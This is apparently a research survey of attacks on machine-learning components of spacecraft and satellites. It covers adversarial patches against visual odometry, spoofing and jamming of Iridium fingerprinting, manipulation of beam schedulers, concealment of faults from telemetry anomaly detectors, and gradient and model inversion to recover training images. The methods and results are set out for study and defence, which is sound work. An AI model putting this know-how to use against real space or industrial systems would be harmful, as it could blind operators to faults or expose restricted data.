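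If an attack hides one crater, the filter loses one measurement but can continue with the others. A false match is worse because it adds a wrong measurement. But each correct match corrects the filter's estimate against a fixed map, so an error should shrink once the attack ends, unless it has grown so large that the software can no longer match craters correctly.

Visual odometry works without such a map, by estimating how far the camera has moved between images and adding up the movements. If an attack adds 1 centimetre to each of 1,000 movements, the total is wrong by 10 metres, and later correct estimates don't remove the error. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an experiment in which Nemcovsky and colleagues placed patches in simulated and real scenes. The patches severely distorted the distance calculated by a visual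 odometry system, and the attack accounted for a sequence of images from different angles. This is stronger evidence of a physical attack on navigation than the projector test, but it does not come from a space system.

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors* uses a targeted attack because an untargeted one may improve the model's output. Its patches push a drone's estimates towards values the attacker chooses. An attacker would need this kind of control to get a slowly growing error through a filter.

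### Two experiments with NASA flight software

Thummala and colleagues ran both experiments in a simulator built on NASA's Core Flight System, a software framework that several NASA missions use, and a NASA platform for testing onboard AI. Neither experiment used an optimised evasion attack.

The first experiment used sensor data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. A regression model learned to predict one component of the change in velocity from other velocities and angles. Malicious software then raised the learning rate to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model. The mean squared error rose from close to zero, at the original learning rate of 0.001, to about 8.8 × 10²⁵.

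Training can diverge like this when each correction is too large. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 2 by one parameter, w, and its loss is the squared error. Each training step multiplies the error by 1 − 8 × the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the error to a fifth of its size. At 0.6, each step reverses the error's sign and makes it 3.8 times as large, so after ten steps it has grown more than 600,000-fold.

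This attack changes how the model learns without changing its input, so it is poisoning rather than evasion. The attacker would have to break into the ground systems, alter the model and write the altered version to the spacecraft's storage. The damage would also be easy to detect. A mean squared error of 8.8 × 10²⁵ means a typical error of about 9 × 10¹². If the model's output is in metres per second, that is more than 30,000 times the speed of light, and a simple range check would reject it. Even without the attack, the mean squared error was about 3 × 10²² at a learning rate of 0.05, so the model was already unusually sensitive to the learning rate.

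The second experiment used real footage of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Thummala and colleagues selected the part in which the navigation system was choosing a landing spot and gave the frames to a crater classifier, which stood in for that system. Malicious software added Poisson noise to each frame before the classifier received it. The classifier had identified unsafe spots in the original frames with more than 50% confidence, but could not find the craters in the noisy ones. The result doesn't show how the rover's own navigation system would have responded.

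Poisson noise replaces each pixel value x with a random whole number whose average is x. The typical deviation is √x, so a pixel of brightness 100 usually changes by about 10. This produces moderate grain on a 0–255 scale. On a 0–1 scale, nearly every pixel would become 0, 1 or 2, and little of the picture would remain. The paper doesn't state the scale, so the strength of the noise is unclear.

The Poisson noise changes a trained model's input, so this is evasion in the broad sense. But the software drew the noise at random, without using the classifier's gradient or outputs, so the experiment measures tolerance of random noise and provides little evidence about how the classifier would handle an optimised change. Thummala and colleagues say they chose Poisson noise for simplicity and could have used FGSM, which would be less visible to mission operators.

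To alter the frames, an attacker would need hidden software on the spacecraft, between the camera and the classifier. Both experiments therefore begin after a successful intrusion.

### False navigation signals

Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite-navigation signals, can also send a spacecraft off course. A GPS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts the times into distances and uses them to calculate its position. An attacker can transmit imitation signals with altered timing, so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. One extra microsecond on one signal adds about 300 metres to the measured distance to that satellite.

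An ordinary satellite navigation receiver calculates its position without machine learning. Spoofing gives it false signals, which its formula processes as designed, so the attacker has no learned model to exploit and needs no gradient or surrogate model. Authenticating the signals or checking the result against another instrument could prevent the attack, but retraining a camera network would not. Spoofing becomes an evasion attack only if the false position goes into a trained model and makes that model err.

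## Can evasion attacks work through radio signals and telemetry?

Some radio receivers and health-monitoring systems contain trained models, unlike ordinary navigation receivers. Researchers have misled such models using recorded signals from Iridium communications satellites and stored telemetry from a Korean satellite. They altered the data in software or sent attack signals through cables, so neither result comes from an attack on a satellite in flight.

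### From radio samples to a label

A receiver measures the incoming radio wave millions of times a second. Each measurement, or sample, is a pair of numbers that together give the wave's strength and its phase (its position in its cycle). A transmitter encodes data by varying the strength, the phase or both. Each encoding scheme, called a modulation, leaves a characteristic pattern in the samples. In QPSK, a common modulation, the samples cluster around four points a quarter of a cycle apart. A modulation classifier is a neural network that takes a list of samples, as an image classifier takes a list of pixels, and scores each possible modulation.

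An attacker who can edit the stored samples can compute a change from the gradient and apply it exactly. An attacker with a transmitter can only add a signal to the legitimate one:

received signal = h₁ × legitimate signal + h₂ × attack signal + noise

h₁ and h₂ describe how much each of the two channels weakens a signal and shifts its phase. Suppose an attack signal that arrives as designed lowers a nearly linear model's score for the correct label by 2.0. If the signal's phase is off by 60 degrees, the score falls by only 1.0. At 90 degrees the score doesn't change, and at 180 degrees it rises by 2.0. At a frequency of 1.5 gigahertz, an error of 5 centimetres in the assumed path length shifts the phase by 90 degrees. Timing is less sensitive to such errors. At 20 million samples a second, the path length has to be wrong by 15 metres to move the signal by one sample.

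*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reports that attacks on a modulation classifier work when their design accounts for the channel and fail otherwise. An attack designed for one receiver's channel affects only that receiver, although the paper also describes a single signal that can fool several. The attacker may not need to know the exact channel. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, Kim and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that uses only the channel's statistical distribution. Despite the title, they modelled the channel mathematically, with random fading, loss over distance and obstruction.

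An image attack usually limits the change to each pixel, whereas a radio attacker's budget is a limit on the transmitter's total power. An attacker with several antennas must divide that power among them, as in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (2020). Power is proportional to the sum of the squared samples, so this is an ℓ2 budget. Engineers express it in decibels (dB) relative to the legitimate signal. At −30 dB, the attack signal has a thousandth of the legitimate signal's power and about 3% of its amplitude.

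### Fingerprinting Iridium transmitters

Some older satellites send messages without cryptographic protection, so a ground station can't be sure who sent them. Fingerprinting offers partial protection. Small imperfections in a transmitter's hardware distort its signal in a characteristic way, which a model can learn to recognise. Fingerprinting requires no change to the satellite, but it authenticates only the transmitter, not the content of the message.

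*SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on SATIQ, a fingerprinting system that authenticates Iridium transmitters. SATIQ's public dataset contains 1.7 million messages, collected over 40 days from 66 satellites with 48 transmitters each. The system reduces the start of each message to a fingerprint and accepts the message if the fingerprint's distance from a stored example is below a threshold.

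In the paper's tests, the attack signals travelled by cable between two software-defined radios, which do most of their signal processing in software. The signals never went over the air, although the paper describes the tests as taking place in the real world. For some tests, a channel emulator between the radios imitated either a rural channel with a clear line of sight or a dense urban channel with none. The legitimate messages were recordings of real Iridium transmissions.

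A jamming attack adds a signal that makes SATIQ reject genuine messages. Smailes and colleagues set the threshold so that SATIQ normally accepted 95% of genuine messages. An optimised jamming signal made it reject half of them at a relative power of about −40 to −30 dB. In an earlier study, random noise needed −2.7 dB, roughly 500 to 5,000 times as much power, to cause the same error rate.

The attacker didn't need to match the phase of the legitimate signal, because Smailes and colleagues optimised the attack signal over many messages and random phases, much as Expectation Over Transformation averages over viewing conditions. The choice of channel made little difference. The researchers had SATIQ's parameters, which are public. They note that an attacker might need more power in a noisy environment, especially if they couldn't tell whether the attack was working.

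An attacker may also be able to poison SATIQ's stored examples if the system updates them automatically. Smailes and colleagues computed a series of messages, each close enough to the last to be accepted but different enough to replace the stored example, until the system accepted a different transmitter. The attack became harder as the acceptance threshold became stricter, and eventually failed. A version that kept the original transmitter accepted as well, which would make the attack harder to notice, failed at thresholds below about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment ran entirely in software and assumed that the attacker had the model's parameters and some way to insert messages. Smailes and colleagues don't know whether inexpensive radios could reproduce the messages accurately enough. They suggest that operators control when the examples are updated, but did not test this.

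**Spoofing.** When an attacker replays a genuine message, their radio adds its own fingerprint to the signal. In the spoofing attack, the attacker tries to remove that fingerprint. Adjusting the signal by gradient descent worked poorly, with SATIQ accepting fewer than 10% of the false messages until the adjustment was strong enough to replace the signal altogether.

Smailes and colleagues then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network corrected messages before transmission and the other tried to distinguish them from genuine ones. The results below are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of fake messages SATIQ accepts equals the share of genuine messages it rejects. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

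| Channel | Plain replay | Replay corrected by the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, clear line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense city, no line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The correction made a large difference only in the rural channel. Over a bare cable, SATIQ already performed close to chance before the attacker optimised anything, and in the city channel the GAN couldn't consistently undo the fading. The attack worked almost equally well with other radios of the same model.

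The network that had learned to recognise false messages was also a useful defence. It detected replayed messages with an equal error rate of 0.4%, including those from radios of the same model that it had not seen in training. It needs genuine messages from only one transmitter, so the operator of a single satellite could use it. But it was much less accurate on an older set of replays made with a different model of radio, so an operator would have to train it on many kinds of radio. On that older set, its error rate was 15.9% and SATIQ's was 7.7% when each message was compared with 16 stored examples. With only one example, the rates were 19.4% and 18.8%, so using more examples reduced SATIQ's error rate much more than the new detector's.

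### Steering a controller through what it observes

A learned anti-jamming controller observes the radio spectrum and chooses a channel, and it is trained with rewards for successful transmissions. An evasion attack tricks the controller into choosing a bad channel, whereas ordinary jamming overwhelms the signal. Suppose the controller has four channels and prefers the one with the least recent interference. An opponent could put weak interference on three of them, then strongly jam the fourth when the controller switches to it. If the controller keeps learning during use, the misleading interference also changes its parameters, which makes this a poisoning attack too.

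An attacker may not need to interfere constantly. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes attacks that alter every observation from more covert ones that alter only a few at well-chosen moments. Both kinds assume access to the controller's inputs, which an attacker working over radio seldom has. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) notes that a jammer sees only part of the radio environment and knows little about the feedback its victim receives. The paper's learned jammer periodically stops transmitting to listen.

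For satellites, the evidence comes mainly from related radio systems. One of the closest is the scheduler that assigns a satellite's beams in beam hopping. In *JANUS*, Aviv, Idan and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on such a scheduler by a group of compromised user terminals, which send ordinary traffic to users in areas that compete with the victim's. For example, a satellite might have two beams for three areas with demands of 50, 40 and 30. If the attacker raises the lowest demand to 45, the area with a demand of 40 loses its beam.

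Aviv and colleagues tested a scheduler that ranks areas by demand and others trained by reinforcement learning. The attack cut off the victim in 98.7% of the ranking scheduler's single decisions and in about 67% to 92% of the learned schedulers'. In longer attacks, the ranking scheduler excluded 94.8% of victims for the whole period, and the learned schedulers reduced the data reaching the victim by at least 77% to 81%. The weakness therefore lies largely in trusting observed demand, so replacing the learned model with a simple rule would not remove it. Limiting how long one area can keep a beam and making other changes to the schedulers reduced the effect.

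*Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result, also from simulation. The researchers attacked their own learned scheduler with FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM, and PGD, and report that its performance remained stable. According to Aviv and colleagues, these attacks changed the scheduler's information about link gain, which is how well a signal gets through to each user. The changes were also kept small, whereas an attacker with compromised terminals can raise apparent demand by as much as the terminals' traffic allows. The result is therefore weak evidence that the scheduler would withstand an attack like JANUS.

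### Raising false alarms and hiding faults in telemetry

Many telemetry detectors learn to reproduce or predict normal readings, and raise an alarm when the result differs too much from the actual readings. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes one for reaction wheels, the motor-driven wheels that turn a satellite. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to reconstruct abnormal data badly. A typical rule for n readings is

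alarm if (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n > threshold

where each d is the difference between a reading and its reconstruction. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a fault produces differences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The average square is 0.21, so the detector raises an alarm. An attacker who edits the last reading to reduce its difference to 0.5 brings the average down to 0.07 and hides the fault. But the autoencoder reconstructs each reading partly from the others. If the edit also increases two of the other differences to 0.4, the average is 0.145 and the alarm still goes off.

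It is therefore easier to cause a false alarm than to hide a fault, because inconsistent readings are enough to trigger an alarm, while hiding a fault requires false readings that are consistent with each other. Either attack requires a way to change the telemetry. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) names intercepting data in transit and manipulating data stored on servers. The paper is mainly about poisoning and draws on work with engineers at ESA's operations centre.

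*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) tested attacks meant to cause false alarms, using data from a real satellite, KOMPSAT-5. The target was a detector that the Korea Aerospace Research Institute (KARI) was using. The detector predicts upcoming readings in each of ten subsystems and raises an alarm when the prediction error is too large. The attack could change each reading by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, which is 0.2 degrees for a temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

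When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, PGD multiplied the average prediction error by 5 to 42, depending on the subsystem. An attack computed on a simpler surrogate model multiplied it by 2 to 26. Under the white-box attacks, the error was always above the threshold, so the detector labelled everything an anomaly. Tariq and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.50 for every subsystem. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real anomalies detected. The prediction errors are clearer evidence than this score, which is hard to interpret because only 1% of the data is anomalous and a detector that flags everything would normally score about 0.02.

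The researchers worked on stored data, but the detector's developers then reproduced the attack on the deployed system. KARI took the system offline while they looked for a defence. The effect was smaller on another detector, which was tested on two public NASA datasets. PGD reduced that detector's F1 score from 0.894 to 0.775 on telemetry from the SMAP satellite, and from 0.950 to 0.687 on telemetry from the Curiosity rover.

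Telemetry models only advise human operators, as Shigol and colleagues note, so false alarms would mostly waste time and make operators trust the detector less. An operator might not suspect an attack, because detectors also make mistakes without one. For example, *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.70 out of 1 on telemetry from two ESA missions, using a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily than missed anomalies. Many spacecraft also still have simple alarms that go off when a reading leaves a fixed range, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026). An attacker trying to hide a serious fault would have to keep the false readings within that range as well as fool the model.

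The KOMPSAT-5 result doesn't show that an attacker could hide a fault, because the attack increased the prediction error and hiding a fault requires reducing it. Better evidence comes from industrial control. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a water-distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors. The researchers' autoencoder-based detector caught 68% of the anomalous readings before they altered the data from 4 sensors, and 12% afterward.

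Replaying old, normal readings worked badly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the sensors, because the replayed values did not match the readings from the other sensors. Erba and colleagues developed two ways to compute values that fit. The first requires full knowledge of the detector. The second requires only recordings of normal operation, which the attacker uses to train an autoencoder that makes abnormal readings look normal. With this second method, the attacker does not have to query the detector and risk setting off an alarm. It also worked against detectors with different architectures. Erba and colleagues ran their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed.

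A spacecraft could be easier to deceive than a water network if the attacker controls an unprotected telemetry link, because they could alter every reading at once and even a simple replay might work. It could be harder for an attacker who controls only one sensor, since its readings have to agree with all the others.

Detection also depends on the choice of detector. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tested several families of detector on a simulated industrial process and on data from a real plant. In the simulation, the best classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at an alarm rate that a control room could handle. But one detector, which perfectly separated four kinds of disturbance from normal operation, missed two others because they reduced the quantity it measured or left it unchanged.

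## What can model inversion reveal about the training data?

A trained image classifier can reveal roughly what a typical member of a class looks like, but usually not a particular training image. The updates that several parties exchange while training a model together can reveal more, sometimes including a recognisable copy of a training image. Researchers have shown this on public photographs, mostly of faces and everyday objects. A brief search found no demonstration on satellite images.

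Different "inversion" attacks can reveal quite different things about the training data. Suppose an operator trains a classifier on restricted satellite pictures of warships. One attack reconstructs a typical member of the class "frigate", producing a picture that the model strongly associates with that label but that may not match any ship the satellite photographed. Another recovers information about a particular picture in the training set. Gradient inversion uses the training updates instead of the finished model.

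### Recovering a face from a name

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked face-recognition models they had trained on seven pictures each of 40 people. The attacker knows a person's name and the model's parameters but has no pictures. The attack starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence in that name. A targeted evasion attack uses the same calculation but limits how much the image can change (the perturbation budget).

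To test the reconstructions, the researchers showed each one to online workers beside five photographs. The workers picked the matching person or answered that none matched. They were correct about 75% of the time with the simplest model, compared with under 20% for guessing. Two deeper networks produced blurrier faces, but the workers still did at least twice as well as guessing.

The attack had an advantage in the face experiment because each class contained only one person, so a typical member of the class was recognisably that person. A satellite model's "ship" class may contain thousands of different ships, and a typical example would not identify any of them. A class with a single subject, such as one prototype aircraft, would be more like the face experiment.

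Fredrikson and colleagues also tried a black-box version that estimated the gradient pixel by pixel. Each image had 10,304 pixels, so one gradient took about 20,600 queries, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds each. They estimated that attacking one of the deeper networks this way would take 50 to 80 days. Rounding the model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 made the faces unrecognisable. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding, for instance by working from labels at the decision boundary.

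The same paper describes an attack on a particular person's record. The target was a decision tree, a model that sorts records by a series of simple questions, trained on answers to a lifestyle survey. The attacker knew the person's other answers and wanted to infer a missing one. The hosting service published how many training records had followed each path through the tree. If 12 records followed the path for "yes" and none followed the path for "no", anyone with those other answers who took part in the survey must have said yes. On two models, this attack produced no false positives for people in the training data, but it was much less precise for anyone else.

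### Searching inside a generator

Raising the model's confidence doesn't guarantee a meaningful picture. In the linear cloud detector's highest-scoring image, every pixel with a positive weight is white and every other pixel is black. If half the weights are positive and the constant is small, that image scores about 50, compared with 1.5 for the real cloudy image. If the weights also have no spatial pattern, the highest-scoring image looks like static.

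*The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to keep the search among realistic images. The attacker first needs a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture. According to the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), the attacker can train one specially or use a ready-made one. The attack then adjusts z instead of the pixels:

minimise −log P(target class | G(z)) + λ × (penalty for unrealistic images)

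Here G(z) is the generated picture and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search can return only pictures that the generator can make, which largely rules out static. But the generator also fills in any details that the target model doesn't determine. If the attacker wants to see a naval base and the generator was trained on images of civilian harbours, the result may include convincing container cranes that appeared in none of the target model's training images.

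*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much each contributes. Most earlier studies counted a reconstruction as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private images, identified it as the right person. Ho and colleagues instead gave the reconstruction and four real photographs of the person to Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts images, and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. The results below come from two of the attacks they re-examined.

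| Attack and target model | Images used to train the generator | Success according to a second classifier | Success according to Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFGMI against ResNet18 | Photographs of faces (FFHQ) | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IFGMI against ResNet18 | Faces in works of art (MetFaces) | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| LOMMA against VGG16 | Faces from the target's own dataset (CelebA) | 90.13% | 79.93% |
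| LOMMA against VGG16 | Photographs of faces (FFHQ) | 63.07% | 55.27% |

Changing only the generator cut the first attack's success from 34.46% to 1.56%. The remaining 1.56% is probably noise, because Gemini also labelled 4.41% of pairs of real photographs of different people as the same person. The target model must still contribute a good deal, since a generator has no information about which face belongs to which name. The experiment measures whether a person is recognisable, but it can't separate leaked details from invented ones. An attacker could repeat the search with several generators and trust only the details that recur.

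The second classifier was misleading because many failed reconstructions are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer between models trained on the same data. In one test, it labelled 89.04% of the reconstructions that showed the wrong face as the target, but only 0.94% of ordinary photographs of other people. Older reported success rates above 90% are therefore probably too high. The success rate measured with Gemini was below 80% in every set-up that Ho and colleagues list.

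### Why would satellites train a model together?

In federated learning, a server sends the shared model's current parameters to several participants. Each participant calculates a gradient or takes several training steps on its own images, then sends back the resulting update but not the images. The server averages these updates, adjusts the model and starts another round.

*Resource-Aware Federated Mixture-of-Experts with Adaptive Pruning for Onboard Learning* (2026) explains why federated learning could suit a satellite constellation. Satellites have only brief contact with ground stations and limited downlink capacity, and commercial or privacy restrictions may prevent them from sending images freely. The survey *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) adds that an onboard model may have to adapt to changing seasons and an ageing sensor.

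Training in orbit is difficult, however. In the constellation studied in *FedOrbit* (2026), the ground station has no orbit in view in about 47% of training rounds. *CroSatFL* (2026) suggests that links between satellites are often sufficient for them to collaborate, but notes tight limits on power, heat and memory.

Gradient inversion matters more when several owners train a model together without sharing their images, or when an outsider can read the updates in transit. A company that owns all the satellites and the ground station has little reason to reconstruct its own images. The review *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the training procedure and only analyses the updates, from a malicious one, who also alters the model to make it leak more.

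### The exact leak from one neuron

A neuron is a small unit of a network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let s be the rate at which the loss changes with z. The gradient for each weight is s times the corresponding input. The gradient for the bias is s, because the bias is added directly to z. Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the corresponding input.

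Suppose the inputs are the brightness values of three pixels, and a participant sends weight gradients of −0.08, −0.28 and −0.20 and a bias gradient of −0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the exact brightness of each pixel. The attacker doesn't need to know the label or even the weights.

Suppose the participant adds a second image, with pixels of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 and a bias gradient of −0.1. Its weight gradients are −0.08, −0.01 and −0.03. The participant sends only the totals, which are −0.16, −0.29 and −0.23 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives 0.32, 0.58 and 0.46, a mixture of 80% of the first image and 20% of the second. The attacker can't separate the images using this neuron alone, but other neurons may mix them in different proportions, which gives the attacker more equations. A neuron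 that responds to only one image in the batch still leaks that image exactly.

### From one neuron to a batch of 100 images

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of division recovers a single input to any fully connected layer, where every neuron receives the whole input, unless all the relevant gradients are zero. Image classifiers usually have such a layer at the end, so division normally yields a list of internal features instead of a picture.

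To recover the picture, they search for an image that would have produced the same update. The attacker calculates the gradient for a trial image, compares its direction with that of the real gradient, and adjusts the image to bring the two closer:

minimise 1 − cos(angle between the two gradients) + α × roughness

The roughness term measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and α sets its weight. It favours smooth pictures over noise.

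Working from the gradient of a single photograph on ResNet-152, a large trained network, the search recovered recognisable animals in several cases, but it recovered almost nothing from a photograph of a black swan. Some objects appeared twice or in the wrong place, and details tended to be typical of the class rather than faithful to the photograph. A similar attack on a picture of a naval base might therefore reveal that ships were present but give a false idea of the layout.

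Geiping and colleagues then averaged the gradients of 100 small images from CIFAR-100, a public dataset. Most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a person could still easily identify the object in the five best. A participant can't easily tell in advance which images averaging will fail to protect.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) replied in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the attack had relied on two strong assumptions. The first was that the attacker knew the private images' batch normalisation statistics, which are the mean and variance that many networks use to rescale each batch. Participants don't need to share these statistics. When the attacker had to infer them, reconstructions of 16 small images lost detail, and the reconstruction of one larger photograph became unrecognisable.

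The attacker also knew the correct label of every image, and the reconstructions got worse without the labels. Labels can sometimes be worked out from the gradient, but existing methods can't determine how many images share a label. For satellite images, an attacker might be able to infer some labels by calculating the satellite's ground track and guessing which images show mostly sea.

Huang and colleagues also tested defences against an attacker with both advantages. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. One defence, pruning, sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. Another, InstaHide, blends several private images and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values before training.

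| Defence | Accuracy of the trained model | Reconstructions from a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | Resemble the originals |
| Pruning 90% of the gradient | 90.6% | Still recognisable |
| Pruning 99.9% of the gradient | 83.6% | Heavily degraded |
| InstaHide with four images | 90.0% | Structures vaguely visible |
| InstaHide with four images, and 90% pruning | 86.1% | Almost unrecognisable |

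Batches of fewer than 32 images have been judged unsafe even with some weak defences. That could be a problem in orbit, where limited memory may force a satellite to use small batches. Withholding the batch statistics reduces accuracy much less than heavy pruning does, and is probably the first precaution to take.

Encryption can hide updates from an eavesdropper. With secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of all the updates, though Huang and colleagues point out that the server can still attack the sum. Secure aggregation would be weaker when few satellites can report in a round, because the sum then mixes fewer images. *On-Orbit Space AI* describes FedSecure, a scheme that encrypts updates and combines those from each orbit before they reach the ground. Combining them in orbit could help keep the server from seeing any one satellite's update.

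### Does the attack scale to satellite images?

A gradient has one entry per parameter, so an attacker gets at most one equation per parameter to solve for the unknown pixel values. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a batch of 100 has about 307,000. A single 256 by 256 Sentinel-2 image with 13 bands has 851,968. If a network has 10 million parameters, a batch of 12 such images has more unknowns than equations. The attacker would have to supply the missing information from prior knowledge, such as the smoothness of natural scenes or the similarity between neighbouring bands.

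This comparison is only a rough guide, because some equations repeat information and neighbouring pixels aren't independent. Still, it suggests that the result for 100 CIFAR images may not hold for 100 satellite images.

### Attacks and defences since 2025

Newer attacks try to extract more information from each equation or use more prior knowledge. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) extends the division from the one-neuron example to convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detector across an image. The attack first recovers the input to the first fully connected layer by division. It then works backwards, calculating the gradient at each earlier layer and solving for that layer's input until it reaches the image. Earlier versions of this approach could reconstruct only a single training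 example and needed activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) that the attacker could reverse. The paper describes versions for larger images and small batches that do not need reversible activation functions.

Other attacks search inside a generator, as in model inversion, but try to match the gradient instead of the class label. *CENSOR* (2025) describes several that use a GAN. The generator can compensate for information missing from the gradient, but it can also add false details, for the same reason as before.

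In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) used a generator to attack participants who share very little. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a participant trains only a small set of added parameters while the rest of a large model stays fixed. The participant therefore sends less data, which would suit a satellite, and an attacker has fewer equations for reconstructing the training data. The target was a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches. Its shared gradients contained so little information about position that the attack often put patches in the wrong place.

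The researchers had the server add trainable position markers to every layer before training began. In tests with one image per update, this improved the reconstructions by about 10 decibels on CIFAR-10, which means the average squared pixel error fell to about a tenth. The gains were 7.8 decibels on faces and 11.7 on photographs of cars, with images no larger than 128 by 128 pixels.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it announces the design and then follows the procedure. Geiping and colleagues, however, exclude any attacker who modifies the architecture to help the attack, and warn that such changes can make reconstruction nearly trivial. For example, a server could put a fully connected layer first so that the division returns the picture itself. A satellite owner who joins a shared project should therefore inspect the model's design as well as encrypt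 the link.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence that hides the gradient's direction by adding noise only at right angles to it. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4) and the noise is (−8, 6). The participant sends (−5, 10), which points about 63 degrees away from the true gradient and so misleads an attacker who matches directions. The part of the update that lies along the true gradient still has its original length of 5, so a small enough training step should still reduce the loss.

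Noise of a fixed size can swamp the gradient late in training, when the gradient becomes small. Ren and Zhang avoid this by keeping the angle fixed, so the noise shrinks with the gradient. They report that their method balances accuracy and privacy better than earlier defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays. Their proof of protection depends on conditions that a real model may not meet, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks have caused trouble for many defences. Geiping and colleagues argue that only differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result, can guarantee protection.

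### What would be worth stealing?

Restricted imagery is the most obvious secret in a satellite model's training data. Gradient inversion threatens it most directly because the attack is designed to recover the images. An attacker who already has a copy of an image could instead use membership inference on the federated model to check whether a participant trained on it.

A target signature, which is how an object typically appears to a particular sensor, could also be secret. A military operator may not want others to learn which radar reflections its model associates with a certain vehicle. Inverting the trained model might reveal that association without recovering any single training image. If the reconstruction were only an adversarial example, it would be a poor guide to the vehicle's appearance, though it might help the attacker design a decoy.

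Training images could also reveal characteristics of the sensor, such as its true resolution, noise pattern or response in each spectral band. Both kinds of inversion recover such fine details badly. A generator trained on another satellite's images would tend to reproduce that satellite's blur and noise, so the attacker might measure the wrong sensor.

An attacker on a satellite model may have an advantage that the face experiments lacked, a public image of the same place from another satellite. The search could start from that image, with the coastline, roads and piers already roughly right. But if the secret is a new ship at one of the piers, the public image can't supply the ship's few pixels, so the attacker still has to recover them from the gradient.

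## What can membership inference reveal, and how reliably?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has an image tries to determine whether a model was trained on it. The answer may reveal which places interest the model's developer, but it adds nothing to what the image shows. In one experiment on public overhead images, an attack identified a small share of the training images with few false alarms. But if only a few of the attacker's candidate images were in the training set, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct identifications.

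### Low loss as a clue

After training, a model's loss is usually lower on the training images than on new ones. The simplest attack relies on this:

guess "member" if the loss on the image is below a threshold τ

For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label. An image classified with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one with a confidence of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. If τ is 0.1, the attacker flags only the first image as training data.

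The attack works better on an overfitted model, which fits its training images much better than new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) describes an even cruder attack, which labels an image a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the model's training and test accuracy. If a ship classifier is right about all its training images and 92% of new ones, the attack correctly labels all the members and 8% of the non-members, so it is 54% accurate overall.

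### What average accuracy hides

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the loss-threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a test accuracy of 92%. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right to classify the image as a non-member. The attack can therefore rule images out but can't reliably identify any that the model trained on. Some images are easy to classify, so a picture of open sea may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

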